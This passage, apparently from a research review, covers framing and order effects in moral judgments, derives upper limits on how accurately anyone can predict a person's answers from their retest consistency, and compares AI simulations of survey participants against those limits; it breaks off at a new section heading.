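### Expertise and a pause for thought

In the 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and how they might respond to other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading before they could answer, and they could take as long as they liked. The typical time spent on the opening case doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds.

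The instructions changed people's answers. Those who received them rated Push and Drop more harshly, and 39% gave their two cases the same rating, compared with 54% of those who received no instructions. But reflection did not noticeably reduce the effect of order. If anything, the people who reflected were better placed to resist it, because the invitation to imagine other versions gave anyone who knew the trolley problem a chance to guess what was coming. Still, they reflected for only a minute or two, and revealing someone's considered judgment might take an afternoon of careful thought.

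Expertise did not clearly protect against order effects either. Among the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. A fifth called themselves experts on these topics, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion before the study. None of these groups showed a detectably smaller order effect than other philosophers. Ethics specialists rated their two cases alike 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% for the remaining philosophers. The researchers advise caution about this contrast because it included only 99 specialists and was one of many subgroup comparisons.

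These results make it unlikely that expertise eliminates order effects, but it may still reduce them modestly. When measured by how often people rated two cases alike, the order effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers as a whole than among the other academics, though the difference could be due to chance. The study would very likely have detected a benefit that removed nearly all of the effect, but could easily have missed one that removed a third of it.

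Framing also had a large effect on how the same participants answered versions of the disease problem. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the options described how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Neither the instructions to reflect nor self-declared expertise on framing effects made a detectable difference.

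People then answered a similar problem with the opposite wording. Their choices were closer to an even split than those of people who saw that wording first, so the wording of the first problem seems to have influenced answers to the second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman say the lack of any benefit from expertise surprised them. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher famous for her work on the trolley problem, to see a moral difference between Push and Switch when the cases came in one order but not the other. Some people may well have views that settled, but claiming expertise or a stable opinion was not enough to identify them in this study.

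The effects on general principles are less consistent. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order of cases and 46% after the other. The 2015 study found no such shift, with 59% endorsing it after one order and 62% after the other. But the cases themselves seemed to matter, as 32% of philosophers who had judged Drop said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. Anyone predicting a person's verdicts from their stated principles would need to consider that recent verdicts may have influenced those principles.

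### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

The psychologist David Mandel argues that people who answer the disease problem differently under the two wordings may be consistent. They might read "200 people will be saved" as meaning that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" as meaning that at least 400 will die. The safe programme would then be better under the first wording than under the second, so it would make sense to choose it under the first and gamble under the second.

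Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two reasons for doubting that this explains their results. The words mean the same in both problems, so if people were simply responding to their meaning, the framing effect should have been as large in the second problem as in the first. Experts on framing should also have known that the numbers were exact, yet the effect was no smaller among them.

Neither reason is conclusive. Someone who read the numbers as minimums might still repeat an earlier choice to seem consistent, which would shrink the effect the second time. The argument about experts is stronger, but it assumes that knowing how researchers intend a sentence changes how one reads it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that there could be other ways to interpret the pattern as rational.

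If Mandel is right, many people who seem to give inconsistent answers are answering two different questions, and a predictor should not treat this as instability in their moral views. A test would be to state that exactly 200 people will be saved and exactly 400 will die, and see how much of the effect remains. Mandel's explanation doesn't extend to order effects, because the text of Switch is the same whether it comes before or after Push. That makes it harder to argue that people are answering a different question, although reading Push first might draw their attention to something in Switch that they would otherwise overlook.

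### Mood, language and familiarity

The evidence that passing moods change moral judgments is weak. Most of it concerns disgust, which researchers induce with something unrelated to the case, such as a foul smell or a bitter taste. In a well-known experiment, people who breathed in a bad smell judged incest more harshly than others. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of d = 0.11, with the largest effects from tastes and smells. After they corrected for signs of publication bias, the estimate fell to −0.01. They regard 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the studies had design flaws that could have inflated the result.

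An effect of 0.11 would move an evenly divided group by about four percentage points. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, add that when unrelated disgust does make a difference, it usually makes a judgment slightly harsher without turning approval into condemnation. They distinguish this from disgust at the act itself, such as revulsion at a corrupt politician. Disgust at the act may influence a judgment much more, but it can also draw attention to something morally relevant, so treating it as mere interference would be a mistake.

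These results concern only disgust. Fear, grief or exhaustion might have larger effects, but the disgust studies don't justify assuming that knowing whether a person is in a bad mood would much improve a prediction of their moral verdicts.

In an early pooled estimate, people were more willing to push the man in the footbridge dilemma when they read it in a foreign language (d = 0.52). The effect was much smaller for diverting the trolley (d = 0.11). In *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021) report two studies, with plans published in advance, that gave German speakers dilemmas in German or English. Neither study found a reliable difference, and they conclude that any effect must be small or depend heavily on context. The first study included only 64 people after exclusions, so its result for the footbridge dilemma alone is not strong evidence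 against the earlier estimate.

People seem to judge a wrongdoing a little more leniently when they have read about it before. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, texted 607 people headlines about corporate misconduct over 15 days. On a scale of unethicality from 0 to 100, participants rated the repeated cases 79.4 and new ones 80.9, apparently in part because the repeated cases made them less angry. The direction of this shift is predictable, but 1.5 points would rarely change anyone's verdict.

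### How many judgments depend on framing

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that if order or wording can change our immediate moral judgments, those judgments are unreliable and we should not trust them without independent support. His critics reply that order and wording affect too few judgments to justify this distrust.

Demaree-Cotton estimated the size of these effects by treating the gap between two framings in each study as the chance that a person's answer depended on the framing. In the Nick's car example, the gap between 88% and 66% gives a 22% chance. The average across the significant results was about 20%, so she concludes that roughly 80% of the judgments would have stayed the same. She notes that Sinnott-Armstrong himself gives a 45% chance of error as an example of too much, and 20% is well below that. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) cites her analysis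 to support his claim that differences in order leave the vast majority of moral beliefs unaffected. He treats the disease problem as an outlier.

McDonald, Yin and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, reject May's estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019) and argue that framing would be a problem for moral judgments even if he were right about its extent. In the 2021 meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues say the 80% figure is flawed because a difference between groups is not the chance that a randomly chosen person would change their answer, and because Demaree-Cotton left out many published studies. They add that even a small amount of unreliability may be too much when a mistaken moral judgment could break up a family or a friendship.

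They are right that the difference between groups gives only the minimum share of people whose answers could have changed. In the example of Nick's car, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. The 80% figure for unaffected judgments is therefore closer to a best case than an average for the studies in question. But Demaree-Cotton left results with no significant framing effect out of her average, which makes framing look more powerful than it is across all the cases researchers have tested. These two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which bias is larger.

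The two sides also count different things as moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley experiment because both tested what people would choose, not what they thought was morally right. McDonald and colleagues included the disease problem, and it dominates their results. Demaree-Cotton suspects that framing affects choices more than moral verdicts. If so, predictions of what someone will choose should allow for larger framing effects than predictions of what they will call wrong.

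Kumar and May argue that the dilemmas in these studies are unusually hard. They know of no evidence that wording or order would stop people from condemning someone who deliberately poisons an innocent co-worker. They also note that framing rarely moves the average answer across the midpoint of the scale, and that when it does, the averages are so close to the midpoint that people were probably ambivalent anyway. The average ratings of Switch fit this pattern, moving from 3.2 to 4.2 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. But averages are better evidence about groups than about individuals.

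Framing seems likely to have less effect on firm, everyday moral views. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing effects weakened or disappeared when people had strong attitudes or a personal stake. This fits the kidney studies, which didn't vary the framing but found that people hardly ever changed their answers to easy choices. The dispute is partly over whether to describe moral judgment by its many easy cases or by the hard ones, where someone is more likely to want a prediction.

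Demaree-Cotton qualifies her own optimism by noting that, outside a laboratory, several framings may act on a person at once. If three framings each had an independent 20% chance of determining the answer, the chance that at least one did so would be about 49%. As far as she knew, nobody had tested how such framings combine, and they might overlap or cancel out.

She has also reconsidered what such figures show. In a later comment on May's work, *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, she questions her earlier assumption that a belief must come from a defective process if an irrelevant factor could have changed it. Whether the process is defective matters for whether the belief is justified, but a prediction still has to allow for the change.

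Framing may change how firmly people hold a verdict even when the verdict stays the same. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that philosophers need to take account of this even if framing seldom reverses a judgment. Beliefs about which features of a case matter may be steadier. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect these beliefs. So someone could keep believing that it matters whether a death is a means or a side effect, but give it more weight on one occasion than another.

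A predictor who knows how a question was framed can put much more trust in an answer that goes against the framing, because the person is more likely to give the same answer under a different one. In the example of Nick's car, 88 out of 100 people judge the lie to a friend to be worse when the order encourages that answer. If framing only ever pushes people in one direction, as Demaree-Cotton's calculation assumes, 22 of those 88, or a quarter, would not have done so in the other order, while the 12 who resisted the framing would have given the same answer either way.

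Predictors would also benefit from knowing whether some people are more susceptible to framing than others. Demaree-Cotton points out that an average of 20% could mean that everyone's judgment depends on the framing a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time and the rest never are. She suspects something in between, with different people vulnerable to different kinds of framing. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested the same people under different framings, using four kinds of framing, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. To find out whether the same people are swayed each time, researchers would also have to repeat each framing to separate its effect from noise.

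## How to calculate the highest accuracy a predictor can reach

If people repeat their answers to yes/no questions 82% of the time, the best possible predictor could get between 82% and 90% of their answers right. It can be more accurate than a person's own earlier answers because those contain noise, which a predictor can leave out.

### Why retest agreement is too low

Suppose the kidney volunteer picks patient A with a steady probability p, and that answers on different days are independent. Two answers match when both are A or both are B:

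retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A predictor that always names the volunteer's more likely answer is right whenever the volunteer gives it:

ceiling = the larger of p and 1 − p

With p = 0.8, retest agreement is 68% and the ceiling is 80%, which a predictor reaches by always predicting A. No other strategy does better, because the predictor has no way to tell which sessions will produce a B. If it predicted A in nine sessions out of ten and B in the other, it would be right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time.

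Retest agreement is lower because either of the two answers can be the unusual one, whereas the predictor always gives the usual answer. An AI system that simulated the volunteer perfectly, and so also picked A at random 80% of the time, would therefore match the real volunteer in only 68% of sessions. A cruder system that always picked A would match in 80%.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, uses a more general version of the agreement formula. If two observers are right with probabilities m and p, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability mp + (1 − m)(1 − p). When both are right 95% of the time, they agree only 90.5% of the time.

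Retest agreement is the accuracy of a predictor that repeats one old answer. With more old answers, the predictor can predict the majority answer. For the volunteer, three old answers raise its accuracy from 68% to 74%, and nine raise it to 79%, just short of the ceiling.

Dividing a system's accuracy by people's retest agreement can therefore be misleading. The predictor that always says A only needs to know which patient the volunteer usually chooses, but it would score 0.80 / 0.68, or 118%, which looks like superhuman knowledge of the volunteer.

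### The range for yes/no questions

Researchers rarely know p for each question. More often they have asked many questions twice and know only the average agreement, a, which is enough to put limits on the ceiling.

For the lower limit, let m be the probability that a person gives their usual answer to a question. Agreement on that question is m × m + (1 − m) × (1 − m). Since m is at least one half, 1 − m is no larger than m, so replacing one factor of (1 − m) with m cannot make the sum smaller. The replacement gives m × m + m × (1 − m), which equals m. Agreement is therefore at most m on every question, so average agreement is never higher than the average ceiling.

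If every answer is either fixed or a coin flip, the highest accuracy a predictor can reach equals the rate at which a person gives the same answer when asked twice. Suppose someone always gives the same answer to 64 questions out of 100 and flips a coin on the other 36. Asked all 100 questions twice, they would repeat their answers on the 64 and on about 18 of the 36, or about 82 in total. A perfect predictor would also get about 82 right, the 64 fixed answers and about 18 of the rest.

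The upper limit takes a little algebra. Agreement on one question can also be written as 1 − 2m(1 − m). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a perfect square:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2m − 1)²

If every question has the same m, then taking the square root and solving for m gives

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If a = 0.82, then 2a − 1 is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and m is 0.9. Someone who gives their usual answer to each question 90% of the time therefore has the same retest agreement as the person with 64 fixed answers and 36 coin flips. But a perfect predictor would be right 90% of the time for the first person and 82% of the time for the second.

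If m varies between questions, the ceiling falls below this limit. The average of a set of numbers is never greater than the square root of the average of their squares. For 0.6 and 1, for example, the average is 0.80, while the squares average 0.68, whose square root is 0.82. Applied to the values of 2m − 1, this rule means that their average is at most √(2a − 1). So for any mixture of yes/no questions,

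a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 0.82 is realistic, since *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports an average human retest accuracy of 0.82 over 68 survey questions. If these were all yes/no questions and only exact matches counted, the highest accuracy a predictor could reach would be between 82% and 90%. A measure that gives partial credit for near misses needs a different calculation.

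The same mathematics applies to the nearest-neighbour rule, a simple machine prediction method that gives a new case the label of the most similar past case. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, with unlimited examples and two possible labels, the rule's error rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error rate any method could achieve. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) revisits this result. Using a person's old answer as the prediction is like using a neighbour identical to the new case, so the error rate is exactly 2R(1 − R). For the volunteer, R is 0.2, so the rate of disagreement is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.

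### Three or more options

When a question has several options, agreement is the sum of their squared probabilities. Suppose someone picks the first option 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%. Agreement is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 54%, and the highest accuracy a predictor can reach is 70%.

The ceiling is again at least as high as the agreement, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. If we multiply each probability by m, the largest one, instead of by itself, no term gets smaller. The new terms add up to m, which is the ceiling, because the probabilities add up to 1. *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018) proves the same result in terms of errors, that the lowest possible error rate is never greater than the rate of disagreement.

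For the upper limit, notice that the sum includes m² and that none of the other terms is negative. Agreement is therefore at least m², which means that m is at most the square root of the agreement. The rule about averages and squares extends this to a whole set of questions:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ √a

| Average retest agreement | Ceiling, yes/no questions | Ceiling, any number of options |
|---|---|---|
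| 60% | 60–72% | 60–77% |
| 70% | 70–82% | 70–84% |
| 80% | 80–89% | 80–89% |
| 82% | 82–90% | 82–91% |
| 90% | 90–95% | 90–95% |

The extra options make little difference to the upper limit when agreement is high. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a study of how well an eavesdropper could identify the websites someone visits, uses a version of the Cover–Hart limit that accounts for the number of options. At 82% agreement, that version gives an upper limit of 90.0% with two options and 90.3% with three.

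Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, and asked them again two weeks later. Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. If the two answers were independent and people's views had not changed, the highest accuracy a predictor could reach was between 79.5% and 89.2%. An AI system could therefore match these participants' answers more often than they repeated them, and that would not by itself indicate an error.

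### When few repeats make people look too consistent

Asking each question many times gives a more direct estimate of the ceiling, because the share of a person's answers that match their usual answer approaches m. With few repeats, this share is too high on average.

Someone who answers by flipping a coin has an m of exactly 50%. But ten flips split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and any other split makes one side look like the person's usual answer. On average, the more common side comes up 6.2 times in ten, so the coin flipper looks 62% stable.

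| Times the question is asked | Average apparent stability of a coin flipper |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 100 | 54% |

The bias is tiny for someone with a clear preference. If a person's true rate of picking A is 80%, ten answers give an average score of 80.1%, because B almost never gets the majority by chance. The bias mainly affects close calls, which are also the hardest to predict.

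Counting matching pairs can avoid this problem. The volunteer's ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 28 are both A and one is both B, so 64% of the pairs match. A coin flipper's pairs match 50% of the time on average, however few answers there are. A researcher can average the percentage of matching pairs over many people and questions, then use the limits above. For one person, the percentage is too erratic to use this way and can fall below 50%, where the yes/no formula requires the square root of a negative number.

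Another way is to find each person's most common answer in half of the sessions and measure how often they give it in the other half. This estimate tends to be too low, because the most common answer in a few sessions is sometimes not the person's usual one. The other estimate tends to be too high, so the highest possible accuracy probably lies between the two.

The method used to estimate the accuracy ceiling can matter more than the choice of predictor. In emotion labelling, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* reports that a measure of how close classifiers came to their ceiling ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the classifier and the estimation method. A value above 1 would mean that a classifier had exceeded its estimated ceiling.

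### Memory and drift

The formulas assume that the two answers are independent and that the person's probability of each answer stays the same. Memory violates the first assumption. Suppose the volunteer remembers and repeats the previous answer a quarter of the time, and otherwise decides afresh with an 80% chance of A. Agreement is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76

A researcher would calculate an upper limit of 86% from an agreement of 76%, but the highest accuracy anyone could reach in predicting this volunteer's fresh decisions is still 80%.

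Drift, or genuine change in a person's views between the two occasions, has the opposite effect. Suppose someone gives their usual answer 90% of the time on every question, but over several months comes to favour the opposite answer on one question in ten. Their answers to the unchanged questions agree 82% of the time. On the others, agreement is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. The average is about 76%, which again gives a calculated upper limit of about 86%, although a predictor that kept up with the changes would be right 90% of the time.

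So the same retest figure can make the ceiling look too high or too low. The errors from memory and drift can cancel out, but it would be optimistic to assume they will. A system that beats an estimated ceiling might have had more recent information about the person.

### Ratings and Spearman's correction

For ratings, the ceiling is the highest correlation a predictor could reach, instead of the highest accuracy. The English psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a formula in 1904 for how noise lowers correlations, and it gives this ceiling directly.

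Suppose the retest correlation is 0.66. People's underlying leanings then account for 66% of the variance in their ratings, and noise accounts for the other 34%.

A perfect predictor would know everyone's leaning exactly. The covariance between leanings and ratings (a measure of how much they vary together) is 66, because the noise is unrelated to the leanings and adds nothing. To get the correlation, divide this by the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances:

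66 / (√66 × √100) = √0.66 = 0.81

Using people's earlier ratings to predict their later ones would give a correlation of only 0.66. As with retest agreement, the perfect predictor does better because its predictions, unlike people's earlier ratings, contain no noise.

Spearman's general formula allows for noise on both sides:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of predictions × reliability of ratings)

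Suppose an AI system always gives the same prediction for the same person and case, so its reliability is 1, and its predictions correlate at 0.60 with people's ratings. Dividing by 0.81 gives 0.74, the estimated correlation between the predictions and people's underlying leanings. Many AI systems' answers vary between runs, so Park and colleagues also corrected for their simulations' inconsistency. That correction is reasonable for measuring how much a system has learned about people. But it assumes a consistency the system doesn't have, so someone who will rely on a single run should correct only for the noise in people's answers.

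The correction is accurate only if the estimate of reliability is accurate. If drift lowers the retest correlation to 0.45, a predictor that correlates at 0.70 with the ratings would have a corrected correlation of 0.70 / √0.45, or 1.04, which is impossible. Recruiting more participants makes the estimate of the observed correlation more precise, but noise still weakens that correlation. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, an old textbook that derives part of Spearman's formula, points out that adding observations does not by itself remove the gap between the observed and true correlations.

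Researchers also have to calculate the ceiling for the same quantity they use to score the predictor. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, point out that a predictor can correlate well with people's answers just by predicting each question's average answer. To remove this advantage, they subtracted that average from each person's answer and analyzed the deviations. In a survey that asked people the same questions about four weeks apart, 61.2% of the variance in these deviations was stable and the rest was noise. No predictor could therefore explain more than 61.2% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.78.

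Of the 61.2 percentage points that were stable, 54.8 reflected how a person answered particular questions and 6.4 reflected a general tendency to give high or low answers. Ahn and colleagues found that people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered only 58% of the question-specific part. This is about what we would expect given the noise in the earlier answers, since 54.8 / (54.8 + 38.8) is 0.59. The survey covered many subjects besides morality, so the percentages may not apply to moral judgments.

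### Averages over many people

The ceiling is much higher for predicting the average of many ratings, because averaging n ratings with independent noise divides the noise variance by n. Let r be the reliability of one rating, so that the signal has variance r and the noise has variance 1 − r. The reliability of the average is then r / (r + (1 − r)/n), and multiplying the top and bottom by n gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

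reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had people rate how strongly properties such as pleasantness apply to a word. A single person's ratings had a reliability of 0.40 when the words appeared without context. For the average of eight people, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 3.2 / 3.8, or 0.84. The highest accuracy a predictor can reach is the square root of this, 0.92, compared with 0.63 for predicting one person's ratings.

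When the target is the group's average, "noise" has a different meaning. It covers anything that makes one person differ from the group, including views that the person has held firmly for decades. Averaging removes these differences along with the slips and whims. A system could therefore come close to the ceiling for averages without any information about how individuals differ. If a moral question divides people into two firm camps, the group's average may be very easy to predict but of little help in predicting any one person's answer.

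Even averages contain some noise. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares AI predictions with average survey ratings from different societies. It estimates a ceiling of 0.90, because about a fifth of the variation between societies in these averages came from which people happened to be sampled.

Researchers define the ceiling on accuracy in different ways. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reports two benchmarks. The lower one is how well a typical rater's answers correlate with the average of everyone else's, and the higher one is the square root of the average's reliability, which approximates what an ideal model could reach. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) uses the correlation between the average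 ratings of two separate groups, which was about 0.92 in one experiment. Both averages contain noise, so a noise-free predictor could correlate with either one at up to √0.92, or 0.96. Taking the square root makes little difference for averages, but for a single person's ratings it raises the ceiling from 0.66 to 0.81.

Averaging can also raise the ceiling for one person. If someone rates the same case five times and each rating has a reliability of 0.66, the average has a reliability of 0.91, and a perfect predictor could correlate with it at 0.95. This changes the target from the person's next answer to something closer to their usual one. The calculation also assumes that people don't repeat an error because they remember their earlier rating.

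### Probability forecasts

A predictor that gives A a 55% probability and one that gives it 95% get the same accuracy, because both predict A. The *Brier score* distinguishes between them by taking the squared difference between the forecast probability of A and the outcome, which is 1 if the person chooses A and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a person chooses A with probability p, and the forecast probability is q. The score is (1 − q)² when the person chooses A and q² when they choose B, so the expected score is

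p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right measures how far the forecast is from the person's true probability, and is zero when the two are equal. The second term, p(1 − p), is the lowest expected score any forecast can achieve. For the volunteer, this minimum is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A forecaster who was certain of A every time would average 0.20, and one who always said 50% would average 0.25.

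Retest agreement gives this minimum exactly, although it gives only a range for accuracy. Agreement on a yes/no question is 1 − 2p(1 − p), so

minimum Brier score = (1 − agreement) / 2

This relationship is linear, so it also holds for averages over many questions. An average agreement of 82% gives a minimum of 0.09, both for the person who gives their usual answer to every question 90% of the time and for the one with 64 fixed answers and 36 coin flips. For the second person, the fixed answers contribute nothing and the coin flips contribute 0.25 each, so the average is 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09.

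Some researchers add up the squared errors for every option, which doubles the score on a yes/no question. The minimum score is then one minus the agreement, for any number of options. Park and colleagues' participants repeated their answers 79.5% of the time, so their minimum would be 0.205. These minimums rest on the same assumptions as before, so memory makes them too low and drift makes them too high.

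Researchers often convert Brier scores into *skill scores*, which show how much a forecaster improves on a simple baseline, such as the share of all participants who chose each option. A perfect skill score of 1 is usually impossible. If 60% of people choose A, the baseline forecast of 60% for everyone has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If noise keeps the expected Brier score from falling below 0.09, the highest possible skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.24, or about 0.63.

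### How the ceiling depends on what the predictor is told

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 79% of philosophers chose the gamble in the disease problem when the options described deaths, and 32% did when they described lives saved. This shows how much the highest accuracy a predictor can reach can depend on whether it is given the wording of the options.

Suppose that half of a group of philosophers see each wording, and the predictor knows these percentages but nothing about the individuals. If it also knows which wording each philosopher saw, it should predict the gamble for those who read about deaths, and be right 79% of the time. For those who read about lives saved, it should predict the safe option, and be right 68% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

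(79% + 68%) / 2 = 73.5%

If the predictor doesn't know the wording, it has to make the same prediction for everyone. Across both wordings, (79% + 32%) / 2 = 55.5% of people choose the gamble, so the highest accuracy it can reach is 55.5%, by predicting the gamble every time. Knowing the wording also lowers the minimum Brier score from 0.247 to 0.192.

The remaining errors, 26.5% even when the predictor is given the wording, may come from stable differences between philosophers rather than noise. Each percentage describes the first answers of many philosophers, some of whom may reliably choose the gamble under either wording. A predictor that also used each philosopher's habits could do better than 73.5%, and would reach 100% if every philosopher always responded to a given wording in the same way.

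A known systematic shift therefore does not limit prediction in the way that noise does. Even an unknown shift may reduce accuracy only a little. Suppose that 90% of people choose A under one wording and 70% under another. A predictor given the wording will still predict A both times and be right 80% of the time on average, the same as a predictor without that information. Information about the wording raises accuracy only when it changes the best guess. In this example it would still improve a probability forecast, lowering the minimum Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15.

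The researcher partly decides what information counts as given. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) discusses this choice for models that predict brain activity. Its ceiling counts everything predictable from whatever stays fixed within a trial. The ceiling would be lower if the aim were to capture only what most people's brains have in common. Similarly, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* notes that its ceilings apply to models that see only the text, so a model that exceeded them by using other information would not prove them wrong.

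Researchers also make this decision when they design a retest, often without stating it. Suppose someone chooses the gamble 90% of the time when the wording describes deaths and 10% of the time when it describes lives saved. Their answers will agree 82% of the time if the researcher repeats the same wording, but only 18% of the time if the researcher switches it. A predictor given the wording can be right 90% of the time, while one that isn't given it can be right only half the time if the two wordings are equally likely. A retest with fixed wording would greatly overestimate how well the second predictor could do. To avoid this, the retest should vary any detail that will vary when the real predictions are made and that the predictor won't be given.

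## How close AI predictors come to people's own consistency

AI systems that imitate particular Americans now match 73 to 75% of those people's answers to the General Social Survey, while the people themselves repeat 79.5% of their answers when asked again two weeks later. The gap is wider on moral questions. In a large test with unfamiliar questions, predictions based on detailed personal information were hardly more accurate than those based on a few demographic facts.

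### Predicting answers to the General Social Survey

An AI interviewer spoke with each of Park and colleagues' 1,052 participants for about two hours, asking about their life story, family, health, work and politics. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, the person's interview transcript and survey answers, withholding some answers for it to predict. They also fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers, including answers to the same questions it was later tested on.

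| Predictor | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest agreement | Progress from commonest answer to retest agreement | Progress if the ceiling is 89.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% | 4% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% | 34% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% | 45% |
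| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% | 53% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

The 92% figure understates how much remains to be learned about these people, because always predicting the most common answer scores 75% on the same measure without using any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline's accuracy and retest agreement a predictor closes. The gap is 20.2 percentage points, and the simulation built from interviews and surveys closes 13.5 points, or 67% of it. The simulation built from demographic facts (age, race, gender, ideology and party) closes only 5%.

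Both measures use retest agreement as the best possible score, but that is only the lowest value the ceiling could have. If the ceiling is at its upper limit of 89.2%, the best simulation has covered less than half the distance to it, and the fine-tuned model slightly more than half.

Both limits may be too high if some participants repeated their answers from memory. Park and colleagues compared their results with earlier estimates of the survey's reliability, which came from three waves of interviews two years apart. On the 131 questions that both studies covered, the two-week retest correlation averaged 0.81, while the estimated reliability averaged 0.73. Genuine change over the two weeks would have made the retest correlation lower than the reliability. Park and colleagues suspect that memory of the first answers, or answering online, raised the correlation.

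For example, if independent answers agreed only 75% of the time, the ceiling would be between 75% and 87%. We then couldn't tell from the retest figure alone whether the fine-tuned model had already reached the ceiling or was still as much as 11 points below it.

The 72.8% figure may also slightly overstate how well the simulation would forecast future answers, because participants gave the answers used for scoring in the same sitting as the survey answers in the prompt. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against answers given two weeks later, accuracy fell to 70.7%. The simulation based on demographic facts lost only 0.1 points. Answers from a single sitting probably share some passing influences, such as a mood or a run of choosing middle options, and a predictor that sees some of those answers can use these influences to predict the others.

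On questions with ordered options, the simulation's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.64, or 0.74 after correction for noise. The corrected figure should be compared with a perfect 1, not with the participants' retest correlation of 0.76, because the correction has already removed the noise. The raw 0.64 should be compared with the square root of 0.76, which is 0.87.

### The moral questions

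Park and colleagues classed 30 of the 150 questions as social and moral attitudes. In one of these, participants judged whether sex before marriage is always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. On the 30 questions, the best simulation predicted participants' answers correctly 69% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 79% of the time. This ten-point gap was the widest for any group of questions, compared with eight points for descriptions of oneself, seven for political attitudes and four for facts and behaviour.

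The researchers also measured how much the predictions agreed with people's answers beyond chance. On the moral questions, the simulation scored 0.40 and the participants' own later answers scored 0.62. By this measure, the simulation achieved about 65% of the participants' consistency, compared with 87% if we divide the two raw accuracies.

Even this result depends partly on having answers to similar questions. To predict someone's view of sex before marriage, the model could use their view of sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16. Its accuracy on the moral questions was 65% with interviews alone and 68% with the other survey answers alone. For a new kind of dilemma, a predictor would not have answers to such similar questions.

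Accuracy on a single question can also be a poor measure of how well the predictor understands the individual. Park and colleagues report question-by-question results for an earlier set of simulations, built with OpenAI's older GPT-4o. These correctly predicted 92% of people's answers on whether abortion should be legal when the woman's health is in serious danger, but the correlation between predicted and actual answers was only 0.27. Most people say yes, so a predictor can be right about most of them while failing to identify those who say no. On spanking children, accuracy was just 39%, but the correlation was 0.46. The simulations often missed the exact answer but still gave some indication of who was more in favour.

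Opinions were easier to predict than behavior. In one task, participants decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger, knowing that their choice might affect their pay. The best simulation's predictions correlated at 0.13 with the amounts people gave, while people's own amounts correlated at 0.45 when they repeated the task. Across this and four similar games, no simulation came closer to people's choices than predicting the average choice for everyone.

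### Twins built from 500 answers

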